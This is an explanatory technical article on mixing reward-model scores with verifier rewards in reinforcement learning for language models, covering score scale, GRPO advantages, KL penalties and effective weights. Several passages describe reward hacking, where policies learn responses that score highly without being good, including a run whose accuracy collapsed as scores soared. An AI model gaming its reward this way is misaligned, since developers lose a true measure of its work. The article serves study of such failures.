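# Mixing reward model scores with verifiable rewards when the scores have no fixed scale

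## Reward models, verifiers and how training uses their scores

In the reinforcement learning stage of language model training, a developer has the model respond to prompts, assigns each response a number, and adjusts the model to make responses with high numbers more likely. The number is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. Rewards come mainly from reward models and verifiers. A reward model is a second neural network trained on choices between pairs of responses. A verifier is a program that checks a response against a known answer or a test. Developers often want to use both, and the obvious way is to add the two numbers, perhaps with a penalty for length. This is a problem because a verifier's reward has fixed values, while a reward model's score has no fixed scale.

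### Fitting a score to preferences

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. A person or a language model can choose the better response. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek had an earlier language model judge each pair four times, averaged the judgments, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner.

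Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (tokens are the word fragments such models read and write) into a single number. This is the reward model score, r, and it can take any value. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices:

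P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the network gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the recorded choice is σ(1.5) = 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had picked the other response, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so a pair that the network already orders correctly changes the network little. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same figures, because only the difference enters the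 loss. The preference data therefore don't determine the score's offset, and in practice they don't determine its scale either.

### What a verifier returns

In *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to training that replaces the reward model with a checking function. For school mathematics, their function extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the known answer. For instruction following, a separate function for each type of constraint tests whether the response obeys it. A correct response received a reward of 10 and any other response 0, although 1 and 0 are the more common values. They chose 10 based on pilot experiments and did not tune it further.

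Verifiers rarely reward wrong answers, but they can fail to reward many correct ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured this on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. They used 750 responses from three language models to compare several rule-based checkers with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They counted the reward model as accepting a response when its score reached a threshold.

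| Checker | Correct responses accepted | Accepted responses that were correct | Incorrect responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule-based checker (math_reward) | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based checker (math_verify, verl version) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, score of 1 or more | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, score of 7 or more | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

Many of these problems were chosen because checkers have trouble grading them or because they are very hard, so the strict checker's 10% should not be generalized to ordinary exercises. Even on this set, the best rule-based checker judged 83.7% of responses correctly, while the reward model reached at most 75.6% across the four thresholds tested. But a reward model can score a solution with one slip in the last line above a page of nonsense, whereas a verifier gives both a 0. Reward models can also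 score an essay or a piece of advice, for which no checking program exists.

A reward model can become less reliable as a policy trains against it, because the policy tends to drift towards responses that score highly without being good. This failure is known as reward hacking, and it is why DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to hacking.

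### From rewards to updates

Nearly all of this training uses policy-gradient methods. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x, the response receives a reward, and the developer's software changes the policy's weights θ according to

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. A is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and a larger A in either direction makes the update larger. Lambert explains that a baseline that does not depend on the response makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

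The methods differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four responses is correct, the verifier rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with three in the denominator instead of four gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The same formula also works with reward model scores. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a different policy loss, writes it for those scores and adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when all the rewards in a group are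 equal.

That case matters a great deal for verifiers. If all four responses fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even though generating the responses took compute. Such uniform groups are common when problems are very easy or very hard for the policy. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time, and writes 16 independent responses per prompt as in *DeepSeek-R1*, will fail on all 16 in 44% of groups. With the 64 responses per prompt of *DeepSeekMath*, this drops to about 4%, but the policy has to generate four times as many responses. A reward model can avoid uniform groups without the extra responses, since its scores will almost always differ within a group, but those differences may not be worth learning from.

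The division by the standard deviation is optional. With it, if only one response in a group of 16 is correct, that response gets an advantage of 3.87; if eight are correct, each gets 1.00. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, gives 0.94 and 0.50 instead. Lambert presents this as a trade-off, because the division favors prompts on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, but dropping it gives less weight to the rare success on a hard prompt, which may be the most useful response in the batch.

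The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network called the value function to predict at each token how much reward is still to come, and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO saves memory by leaving this network out.

### The KL penalty

Developers usually also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective:

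maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps limit reward hacking by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also helps keep the responses varied.

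This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 0.5 the optimal policy favors the better one by exp(2), or about 7 to 1. With β = 0.1 the odds are exp(10), about 22,000 to 1. The reward enters only through the ratio r / β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

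Lambert and colleagues trained their final 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of 10 and β = 0.05, so the optimal policy would multiply the starting model's odds of a correct response by exp(200). No run reaches that optimum. They stopped theirs early and used an intermediate version of the model, because in their experiments scores across the whole test suite usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Values of β also do not transfer between methods. Their version of PPO subtracts the penalty from the raw reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss, next to advantages already divided by the group's standard deviation. Their 0.05 is therefore not comparable with the 0.04 of *DeepSeekMath* or the 0.001 of *DeepSeek-R1*.

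### Adding the rewards together

With several rewards at hand, the simplest course is to give each one a coefficient and sum them:

R = w_v v + w_m m − λ L

Here v is the verifier reward (1 or 0), m is the reward model score, and L is the response length in tokens. The total R replaces r in everything above. With w_v = 1, w_m = 0.2 and λ = 0.0005, a correct 800-token response with a reward model score of 3 receives 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2.

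DeepSeek used a sum of this kind in the second stage of training described in *DeepSeek-R1*. For general prompts, the reward was a reward model score plus a format reward plus the fraction of words in the target language, written without coefficients. The fraction is always between 0 and 1, but the preference loss does not bound the reward model score.

Early attempts to add a reward model score to a verifier reward on the same response worked poorly. Lambert and colleagues tried it on grade-school mathematics at six values of β. The verifier reward alone did better on the mathematics test, and the sum gave noisier results, especially in the average over other tests. Tao and colleagues also report that naive combinations tended to destabilize training. These results are a good reason not to add the raw scores, but they do not show whether the problem was the quality of the scores or their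 size in the sum, which would need quite different remedies.

A developer can tell how much w_v and λ matter from their values, but the effect of w_m also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. With w_v = 1, a correct answer adds 1 to the reward. With λ = 0.0005, 2,000 extra tokens cancel that gain, and a developer can decide whether that penalty is sensible. With w_m = 0.2, five points of reward model score add as much as a correct answer, but what a point represents depends on how the reward model was trained. In the test by Tao and colleagues, AceMath-7B-RM's scores ran over more than six points, with some responses below 1 and others reaching 7. At a coefficient of 0.2, that range is worth more than 1.2, enough for a wrong answer to receive a higher total reward than a right one. Another reward model might rank the same responses in the same order within a range of two points,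 and the same coefficient would then make the whole range worth 0.4.

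## What preference data leave undetermined in a reward model's score

A preference pair contains no score, and many sets of scores explain the same choices equally well. Two reward models trained on the same pairs can therefore differ in offset and, for a separate reason, in scale.

### Offsets that differ from prompt to prompt

Because only the difference between two scores enters the loss, adding a constant b to all of them changes no predicted probability:

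σ((r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

If every item can meet every other in a comparison, this freedom is small. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), which deals with a fixed set of items, removes it with a single condition: the scores must add up to zero. Reward models have far more freedom, because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. The constant can then differ between prompts. For any function b(x) of the prompt x,

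r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so r′ and r predict the same probability for every pair in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the same argument. The two invented reward models below differ only in b(x), which is −3 for the arithmetic problem and +5 for the poem.

| Response | Score from model A | Score from model B |
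|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem, better answer | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Arithmetic problem, worse answer | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Poem, better version | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Poem, worse version | 3.0 | 8.0 |

Both models predict that the better arithmetic answer wins 82% of the time and the better poem 73%. Model A scores the worse poem one point above the better arithmetic answer, model B scores it nine points above, and another choice of b(x) would put it below. No amount of data comparing responses to the same prompt could settle which is right.

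This is also why a single score is not the probability that a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a separate calibration step for applications that need such a probability, such as safety filters. A fixed threshold has the same weakness. When Tao and colleagues tested AceMath-7B-RM by treating every response above a certain score as accepted, they used the same threshold for 250 different problems, so any variation in offset between the problems counted as error. They also measured how often a correct response outscored an incorrect one within groups that contained both, which offsets cannot affect. The median across groups was 92% and the mean was 79%, but 13.7% of groups fell between 40% and 60%, close to chance. The responses in this second test came from a training run on problems that were easier to check, so the two tests are not directly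 comparable.

In practice b(x) is not completely arbitrary, because one network scores all prompts and similar prompts tend to get similar offsets. But the loss does not depend on these offsets, so they are a by-product of the network's starting weights and of what it learned about score gaps within pairs.

In practice, preference data determine even less than the algebra suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. If a prompt has four responses in two separate pairs, only the network's ability to generalize relates the scores in one pair to those in the other. They argue for asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts as well. This would help determine the offsets between prompts, although it is not obvious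 how an annotator should compare responses as different as a poem and a proof.

### What a point of score measures

Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 82 choose response 1. With a gap of 1.5 between the two scores, the reward model predicts 82%, and the average loss is 0.47. Doubling the gap to 3 raises the prediction to 95% and the loss to 0.59, because the model now gives each of the 18 dissenting choices a probability of only 5%. Halving the gap to 0.75 lowers the prediction to 68% and raises the loss to 0.52. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.5, so repeated judgments of the same pair fix the scale.

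The gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the higher-scoring one is chosen. A gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or a probability of 73%. The probability rises to 88% for a gap of 2, 95% for a gap of 3 and 99.3% for a gap of 5.

Sun and colleagues show what this unit depends on. Suppose each response has a true quality q. Each annotator perceives that quality plus a personal error, and chooses the response that looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one) with scale s, then

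P(response 1 preferred) = σ((q₁ − q₂) / s)

Annotators' choices depend only on the ratio of quality q to noise scale s, so the reward model can learn q / s but not q. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the Bradley-Terry model from logistic noise around a difference in quality. If the quality gap is 2 and careful annotators have s = 1, the fitted gap is 2 and they prefer the better response 88% of the time. Hasty annotators with s = 4 would prefer it 62% of the time, giving a fitted gap of 0.5 for the same two responses. The fitted gap also depends on the assumed noise distribution. The 82% preference rate that gave a gap of 1.5 under logistic noise would give 0.92 under normal noise.

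A score gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, which can be very different from how much better that response is. The gap is 4.6 if 99% of annotators prefer a version with one typo corrected, but only 0.85 if 70% prefer a much more thoughtful essay and the rest reject it because they dislike its conclusion.

The scale of a reward model's scores has no connection with a verifier's 1 and 0. If annotators compare a correct proof with an incorrect one and choose the correct one 73% of the time, because the error is hard to spot, the fitted gap between the two scores is 1.0, which happens to equal the gap between the verifier's rewards. If experts choose the correct proof 95% of the time, the fitted gap is 2.9, while the verifier still returns 1 and 0.

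Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so its scores can be transformed in any way that preserves that order. This is true if the developer uses the scores alone to pick the best of several responses. Order is not enough when the developer adds the scores to other rewards, because the size of the gap between two responses' scores can then determine which response has the higher total.

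### Why the fitted gaps keep growing

The 82 votes out of 100 fixed the scale because some annotators disagreed. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the recorded frequency for each pair is 100%. Suppose the network already orders every training pair correctly, with gaps d₁, d₂ and so on, all positive. Multiplying every score by c > 1 lowers every term of the loss:

−log σ(c × d) < −log σ(d) for every d > 0

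A gap of 1.5 has a loss of 0.20, a gap of 3 has 0.049, and a gap of 6 has 0.0025. The loss approaches zero only as the gaps go to infinity, so no finite scale minimizes it. Statisticians call such data separable. How large the gaps become then depends on when training stops and on what limits their growth.

In a toy case, a single score gap d starts at zero and gradient descent adjusts it directly. Each step adds the learning rate times σ(−d), so after a while d + exp(d) is close to 1 plus the learning rate times the number of steps. Ten times as much training adds about 2.3 to the gap. A penalty of k × d² / 2 stops the growth where σ(−d) = k × d. Label noise also stops the growth if the network cannot memorize the individual wrong labels. If a fraction ε of labels is reversed, the gap settles at log((1 − ε) / ε).

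| Training condition | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Learning rate × steps = 100 | 4.6 |
| Learning rate × steps = 1,000 | 6.9 |
| Penalty with k = 0.1, trained until it settles | 1.6 |
| Penalty with k = 0.01, trained until it settles | 3.4 |
| 10% of labels reversed, trained until it settles | 2.2 |
| 1% of labels reversed, trained until it settles | 4.6 |

Every row ranks the two responses the same way, yet the largest gap is more than four times the smallest. In a real network, the gaps depend on shared weights and do not grow independently, so these figures are not estimates for an actual reward model.

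Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for real networks in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models from six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with four random seeds, on 51,200 preference pairs. They labeled the pairs with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and treated its preferences as the true ones, so they could measure how far each new model departed from them.

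They split the score into its factors. The final layer of a reward model multiplies the network's internal state h, a long list of numbers, by a list of weights W. For a pair, this gives

r_chosen − r_rejected = ‖W‖ × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ × cos ψ

where ‖·‖ is the length (norm) of a vector and ψ is the angle between W and the difference in internal states. A larger gap needs a longer W, a longer difference or a better alignment between the two. Hong and colleagues found that ‖W‖ stayed close to its initial value of 1. Their explanation is that the gradient on W is proportional to σ(−gap) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖. Early in training the internal states of the two responses are nearly the same, and later the gap is large enough to make σ(−gap) small, so W never receives much of a push.

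The average length and variance of the difference in internal states increased steadily over training in both 3-billion-parameter models for which they plotted it, with a lengthening tail of very large values. The loss also falls as alignment improves, so there is little reason to expect a smaller cosine to cancel this growth. The gaps should therefore widen and become much larger for some pairs than for others.

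Hong and colleagues go further and call this dispersion the main cause of reward models' failure to generalize. Their evidence is decent but indirect. A loss that pushes the scores apart harder gave less accurate reward models than the ordinary loss, and a regularizer that pulls a batch's average score towards zero reduced the dispersion and mostly improved agreement with ArmoRM. But a loss that ignored the size of the scores did worst in every test, which suggests that size carries some useful information. Mixing rewards requires only the weaker finding that longer training enlarges the differences from which the score is computed and regularization limits them. The experiments did not test learning rate or label noise, so the argument that these also affect the differences rests on the algebra.

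### Drift between checkpoints and between reward models

A developer who trains a reward model for another epoch should therefore expect its score gaps to widen, even if its rankings barely change. With w_m fixed at 0.2, a gap that grows from 4.6 to 6.9 contributes 1.38 to the total reward instead of 0.92. The old and new checkpoints give different scores to the same responses, so this is a true change of units.

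Replacing one reward model with another can change the units more, because the two may have been trained with different losses. Hong and colleagues' comparison includes four losses that treat scale differently. The accuracies are for their 1-billion-parameter Llama model, tested on new pairs of responses to the training prompts.

| Loss | Effect of multiplying all scores by c > 1 when the pairs are in the right order | Accuracy |
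|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Loss falls without end towards zero | 81.3% |
| Hinge: max(0, margin − gap) | Loss falls until every gap reaches the margin, then stays at zero | 81.1% |
| Normalized: gap divided by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²) | None | 77.9% |
| Bradley-Terry plus terms pushing chosen scores above 0 and rejected ones below | Loss falls without end if the scores have the right signs | 80.3% |

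With the hinge loss, the developer largely sets the scale by choosing the margin. The normalized loss leaves the scale free, so a model that scores two responses 0.1 and −0.1 does as well as one that scores them 100 and −100. The accuracies of the first two are 0.2 points apart and don't reflect this. Benchmarks for reward models usually report the same kind of accuracy, which is how often the better response of a pair gets the higher score. Multiplying the scores by any positive number leaves it unchanged, so a developer who switches to a reward model with a better benchmark result can't infer its scale from that result.

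Even for one reward model, treating a point as a unit of log-odds can be badly wrong, as the acceptance rates that Tao and colleagues measured for AceMath-7B-RM show. For one correct and one incorrect response drawn at random from their test, the chance that the correct one scores at least 7 and the incorrect one below 1 is 0.624 × 0.536, or 33%. The chance of the reverse is 0.083 × 0.181, or 1.5%. Among such pairs, which differ by more than six points, the higher score therefore belongs to the correct response about 22 times as often as to the incorrect one. If a point were a unit of log-odds, the ratio would be over exp(6), or about 400. Most of these random pairs answer different problems, so varying offsets probably explain part of the discrepancy. The problems were also unusually hard to grade, and correctness is not quite the same as preference. Still, a six-point lead from this model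 does not make it nearly certain that the higher-scoring response is correct.

### Drift while the reward model stays frozen

The reward model's weights do not change during reinforcement learning, so a given response always gets the same score. The average score can still change a lot because the policy learns to write different responses. Some of that change is what training is meant to produce, and the rest is reward hacking.

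In an appendix, Tao and colleagues describe training a model on four sets of mathematics problems with AceMath-7B-RM's scores as the only reward. They tracked its accuracy on MATH500, a separate test of 500 problems.

| Training problems | Mean reward model score | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to verify | From below 5 to over 30 by step 100, and above 40 by step 150 | About 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
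| Mixed | Continued past 35 | About 80% at step 100, near zero at step 150 |
| Easy to verify (OpenMath) | Slower, steadier rise | About 80% by step 120, then stable |
| Easy to verify (DAPO) | Moderate rise | Stable at about 75% to 78% |

On the hard-to-verify problems, the policy's mean score rose by more than 35 points while its ability to solve MATH500 problems disappeared. The mixed run may be more worrying for anyone watching a training curve, because accuracy was still at its best at step 100 but had collapsed by step 150. The failure could not have been detected from a rising score alone, because the score also rose in the two successful runs.

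The accuracies fit Qwen3-4B-Base, the stronger of the paper's two models, whose listed settings include a KL coefficient of zero. If those settings apply here, a KL penalty might have slowed or prevented the collapse. The main results also give 79.6% on MATH500 for reward-model-only training on hard-to-verify problems, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy near zero. An earlier checkpoint could explain the difference. A copying error is also possible, because the same table has identical figures for the hard-to-verify and mixed runs on all four easy-to-verify tests.

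Hong and colleagues saw a milder version of this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against one of their ordinary reward models and also scored its responses with ArmoRM. The reward model's scores kept rising, but ArmoRM's stopped improving in the second half of training. Their tests suggest that this may have happened because training changed the policy so much that it was in effect a language model unfamiliar to the reward model. On new prompts answered by the language models that had written the training responses, the reward models' agreement with ArmoRM's rankings was 0.705, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. When four unfamiliar language models wrote the responses, agreement fell to 0.587.

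Hong and colleagues found a related sign in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely available reward model. The effective rank of its internal states, which is roughly the number of independent directions along which they vary, was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on an unseen benchmark. For a model trained on the same data with their regularizer, the values were 33.5 and 33.6. They interpret the increase in the unregularized model as overfitting. If they are right, its scores are least dependable on text unlike its training pairs, which is the kind of text a policy ends up producing when it is trained to maximize those scores.

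The hard-to-verify run collapsed because the policy exploited the reward model's errors, so rescaling the scores can't fix it. Suppose four responses to one problem score 45, 32, 31 and 28, and the first is worthless text that the reward model overrates. GRPO subtracts the mean of 34 and divides by the standard deviation of 6.5, which gives advantages of 1.69, −0.31, −0.46 and −0.92. Subtracting 30 from every score first, or dividing them all by 10, gives the same advantages. Training makes the worthless response more likely in each case, because normalization preserves the order of the scores, which wrongly ranks that response first. Tao and colleagues used GRPO, so their run probably had this normalization and collapsed anyway. Adding a verifier that gives the first response a 0 and the others a 1 would make the worthless response less likely, but only if the verifier's reward has enough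 weight in the sum.

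## How the score's scale changes the effective weight of each reward

Whether a verifier can counter a reward model that overrates a wrong answer depends on the coefficients and the scale of the scores. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a mathematics problem. A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and the total reward is R = v + 0.5 m, where v is the verifier's reward and m is the reward model's score. Each response's advantage is its total reward minus the group's mean. The last two columns repeat the calculation with every m four times as large, as a longer-trained reward model might give.

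| Response | v | m | Total | Advantage | Total with 4m | Advantage with 4m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.05 | −1.2 | −2.7 |

With the original scores, training makes both correct responses more likely and both wrong ones less likely, though the effect on C is small. With the larger scores, training increases the probability of C almost as strongly as that of B, and it decreases the probability of A. The coefficients are still 1 and 0.5, and the scores rank the four responses in the same order.

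For a general factor c, A's advantage is 0.5 − 0.15c and C's is −0.5 + 0.45c. The damage increases in stages as c grows. C's advantage becomes positive when c exceeds about 1.11 and overtakes A's at about 1.67, and A's becomes negative above about 3.33.

| Factor above | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1.11 | C's advantage turns positive, so training reinforces a wrong answer |
| 1.67 | C's total exceeds A's |
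| 3.33 | A's advantage turns negative, so training discourages a correct answer |
| 5 | C's total exceeds B's and is the highest in the group |

The correct responses' average lead over the wrong ones grows from 1.1 with the original scores to 1.4 with the larger ones, because D falls behind faster than C pulls ahead. A developer who tracked only the mean total for correct and wrong responses would mistake the change for an improvement.

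### When a wrong answer overtakes a correct one

A wrong response has the higher total when

w_m × m_wrong > w_v + w_m × m_correct

which is the same as

w_m × (m_wrong − m_correct) > w_v

C's score is 1.2 points above A's, which contributes 0.6 at a coefficient of 0.5. C overtakes A only if the scores are multiplied by more than 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. C's score is 0.4 points above B's, so overtaking B requires a factor above 5. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition for any two rewards that disagree about a pair of responses, and use it to prove that rescaling the rewards can reverse which response GRPO favors.

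Equivalently, the wrong response needs a lead of w_v / w_m points in reward model score, which is 2 in the example. If the original scores were accurate log-odds, a two-point lead would mean that people choose the wrong response 88% of the time. After the scale quadruples, two points equal half a point on the old scale, which corresponds to 62%. Letting the reward model's score outweigh the verifier's can be right, since rule-based checkers reject some correct answers. But the developer should choose the preference rate at which this happens, and here retraining the reward model lowered it from 88% to 62%.

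Dividing w_m by 4 would restore the original totals exactly if the developer knew the factor and it were the same for all responses. But the gaps between a real reward model's scores widen unevenly, so one division may fix most groups and leave others with the same problem. Choosing a small coefficient does not reliably prevent the problem either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering a secondary reward's weight delayed the loss of correctness but did not prevent it, and that a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another.

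### When an offset matters

Adding a constant to every score does not change the advantages in this setup. If every score rises by 10, the totals become 6.1, 6.5, 5.7 and 4.7. The mean also rises by 5, to 5.75, so the advantages are still 0.35, 0.75, −0.05 and −1.05. Dividing them by the group's standard deviation does not alter this, because the constant leaves the standard deviation unchanged. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves this for an extra reward that has settled at the same value for every response. The constant can also differ between prompts, because GRPO computes its baseline from responses to the same prompt. The offsets b(x) that preference data leave undetermined therefore cancel.

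They do not drop out in the following cases.

- **The baseline does not come from the same prompt.** With no baseline at all, the four totals of 4.7 to 6.5 are all positive, so the update pushes up every response, including D, and training becomes much noisier. Subtracting the mean of a whole batch removes an offset that all prompts share. It leaves the differences between prompts, so a batch could push down every response to a prompt with a low offset. PPO's value function can learn such differences, but its predictions are wrong until it has done so.

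- **The developer transforms the scores nonlinearly.** Passing the original scores through σ gives values from 0.35 to 0.80. After adding 10 to each score, all four values lie within 0.0001 of each other, and the reward model has almost no influence. Multiplication has a different effect. If the score counts only for correct responses, the reward is v + w_m × v × m, and adding 10 to m is the same as raising the verifier's coefficient by 10 × w_m.

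- **Some responses receive a fixed value instead of a score.** Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposer*, trained a language model to turn music files into programs. A program that failed to run received the same negative value in place of both its rewards. Those rewards otherwise lie between 0 and 1, so the failures always ranked last. Reward model scores offer no such guarantee. Suppose D could not be scored and received −1 in place of m. Its advantage would be −1.2. If the other three scores were 10 points lower, D would have the highest total and an advantage of 2.55, and training would teach the policy to produce responses that cannot be scored.

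An extreme fixed value avoids this, but it can leave the other rewards with little effect. In a translation experiment, Ichihara and colleagues gave non-Chinese outputs a readability reward of −10, while ordinary translations scored roughly 1 to 3. With GRPO and a Llama model, 1.2% of outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 68.7% without the penalty. But one such output in a group of eight gives the total reward a standard deviation of about 4. After GRPO divides by it, a difference of 0.1 in translation accuracy, a typical spread for that reward, changes the advantage by only 0.025. The penalty does not affect groups whose outputs are all in Chinese.

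### Defining effective weight

The overtaking condition applies to one pair of responses. To describe a whole group, let p be the fraction of responses that pass the verifier and s the spread of the reward model scores within the group. The variance of the total is

Var(R) = w_v² × p(1 − p) + w_m² × s² + 2 × w_v × w_m × Cov(v, m)

The verifier's variance is p(1 − p) because a correct response differs from the mean by 1 − p and a wrong one by p. *DARO* (2025) works through this calculation. The covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong responses, so it is positive when correct responses score higher on average and negative when wrong ones do.

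In the example, p is 0.5, s is 0.768 and the covariance is 0.05. The three terms are 0.25, 0.1475 and 0.05, for a total of 0.4475. If the scores are four times as large, the terms become 0.25, 2.36 and 0.2, for a total of 2.81. The score's term grows sixteenfold because variance grows with the square of the scale.

Standard deviations are easier to compare with coefficients. The advantage before any division by the group's spread can be written as

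w_v (v − mean of v) + w_m (m − mean of m) = w_v √(p(1 − p)) × z_v + w_m s × z_m

Here z_v and z_m are the two rewards after standardization, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The multipliers in front of them show how much each reward contributes, and the effective weight is a multiplier's share of their sum:

effective weight of the verifier = w_v √(p(1 − p)) / (w_v √(p(1 − p)) + w_m s)

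*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to set the weights in a training method. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.384), or 57%, and it falls to 25% with the larger scores. The coefficients alone give 67%, which is right only when the two rewards have equal spreads. Any further reward adds its own term to the denominator. For instance, a penalty of 0.0005 per token adds 0.2 when response lengths have a spread of 400 tokens.

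The table gives the verifier's effective weight for w_v = 1 and w_m = 0.5, and the verifier's share of the variance if the rewards are uncorrelated.

| Spread of scores, s | Effective weight, p = 1/8 | Effective weight, p = 1/2 | Variance share, p = 1/8 | Variance share, p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 67% | 64% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 14% | 20% | 3% | 6% |

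Variance shares are more extreme than effective weights because they square the contributions, so the two measures are not directly comparable. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale supplies 91% of the variance of the sum. Its effective weight by the definition above is 82%.

Effective weight ignores covariance, which matters when two rewards nearly cancel. It also treats all spread alike, whether the differences between scores reflect quality or noise. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) cautions that the size of the gradient depends not only on the contrast between rewards but also on how differently the policy's weights would have to change to favor one response over another. A reward with an effective weight of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily cause half of what the policy learns.

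### Why the weight changes during training

The spread of the verifier's rewards depends on the pass rate, so the verifier's effective weight changes as the policy improves, even if the reward model's scale stays constant. With s = 1 and the coefficients above, the verifier has 40% of the weight on a prompt that the policy solves one time in eight. Its share rises to 50% when half the responses pass, then falls to 40% when seven in eight pass and 33% when 15 in 16 do. When all of them pass, the verifier's weight is zero and the reward model determines the whole advantage for that prompt.

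*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives how the pass rate p affects the average update when a verifier is the only source of reward. If the advantage is the reward minus the mean, the strength of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of one half and 0.11 at one in eight. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation makes the strength proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead, which is 0.50 and 0.33 at the same pass rates, so the pass rate matters less. This partial correction disappears when the reward model dominates the summed reward, because the standard deviation of the total is then close to w_m s, which hardly depends on p. The verifier's part of the update is again roughly proportional to p(1 − p).

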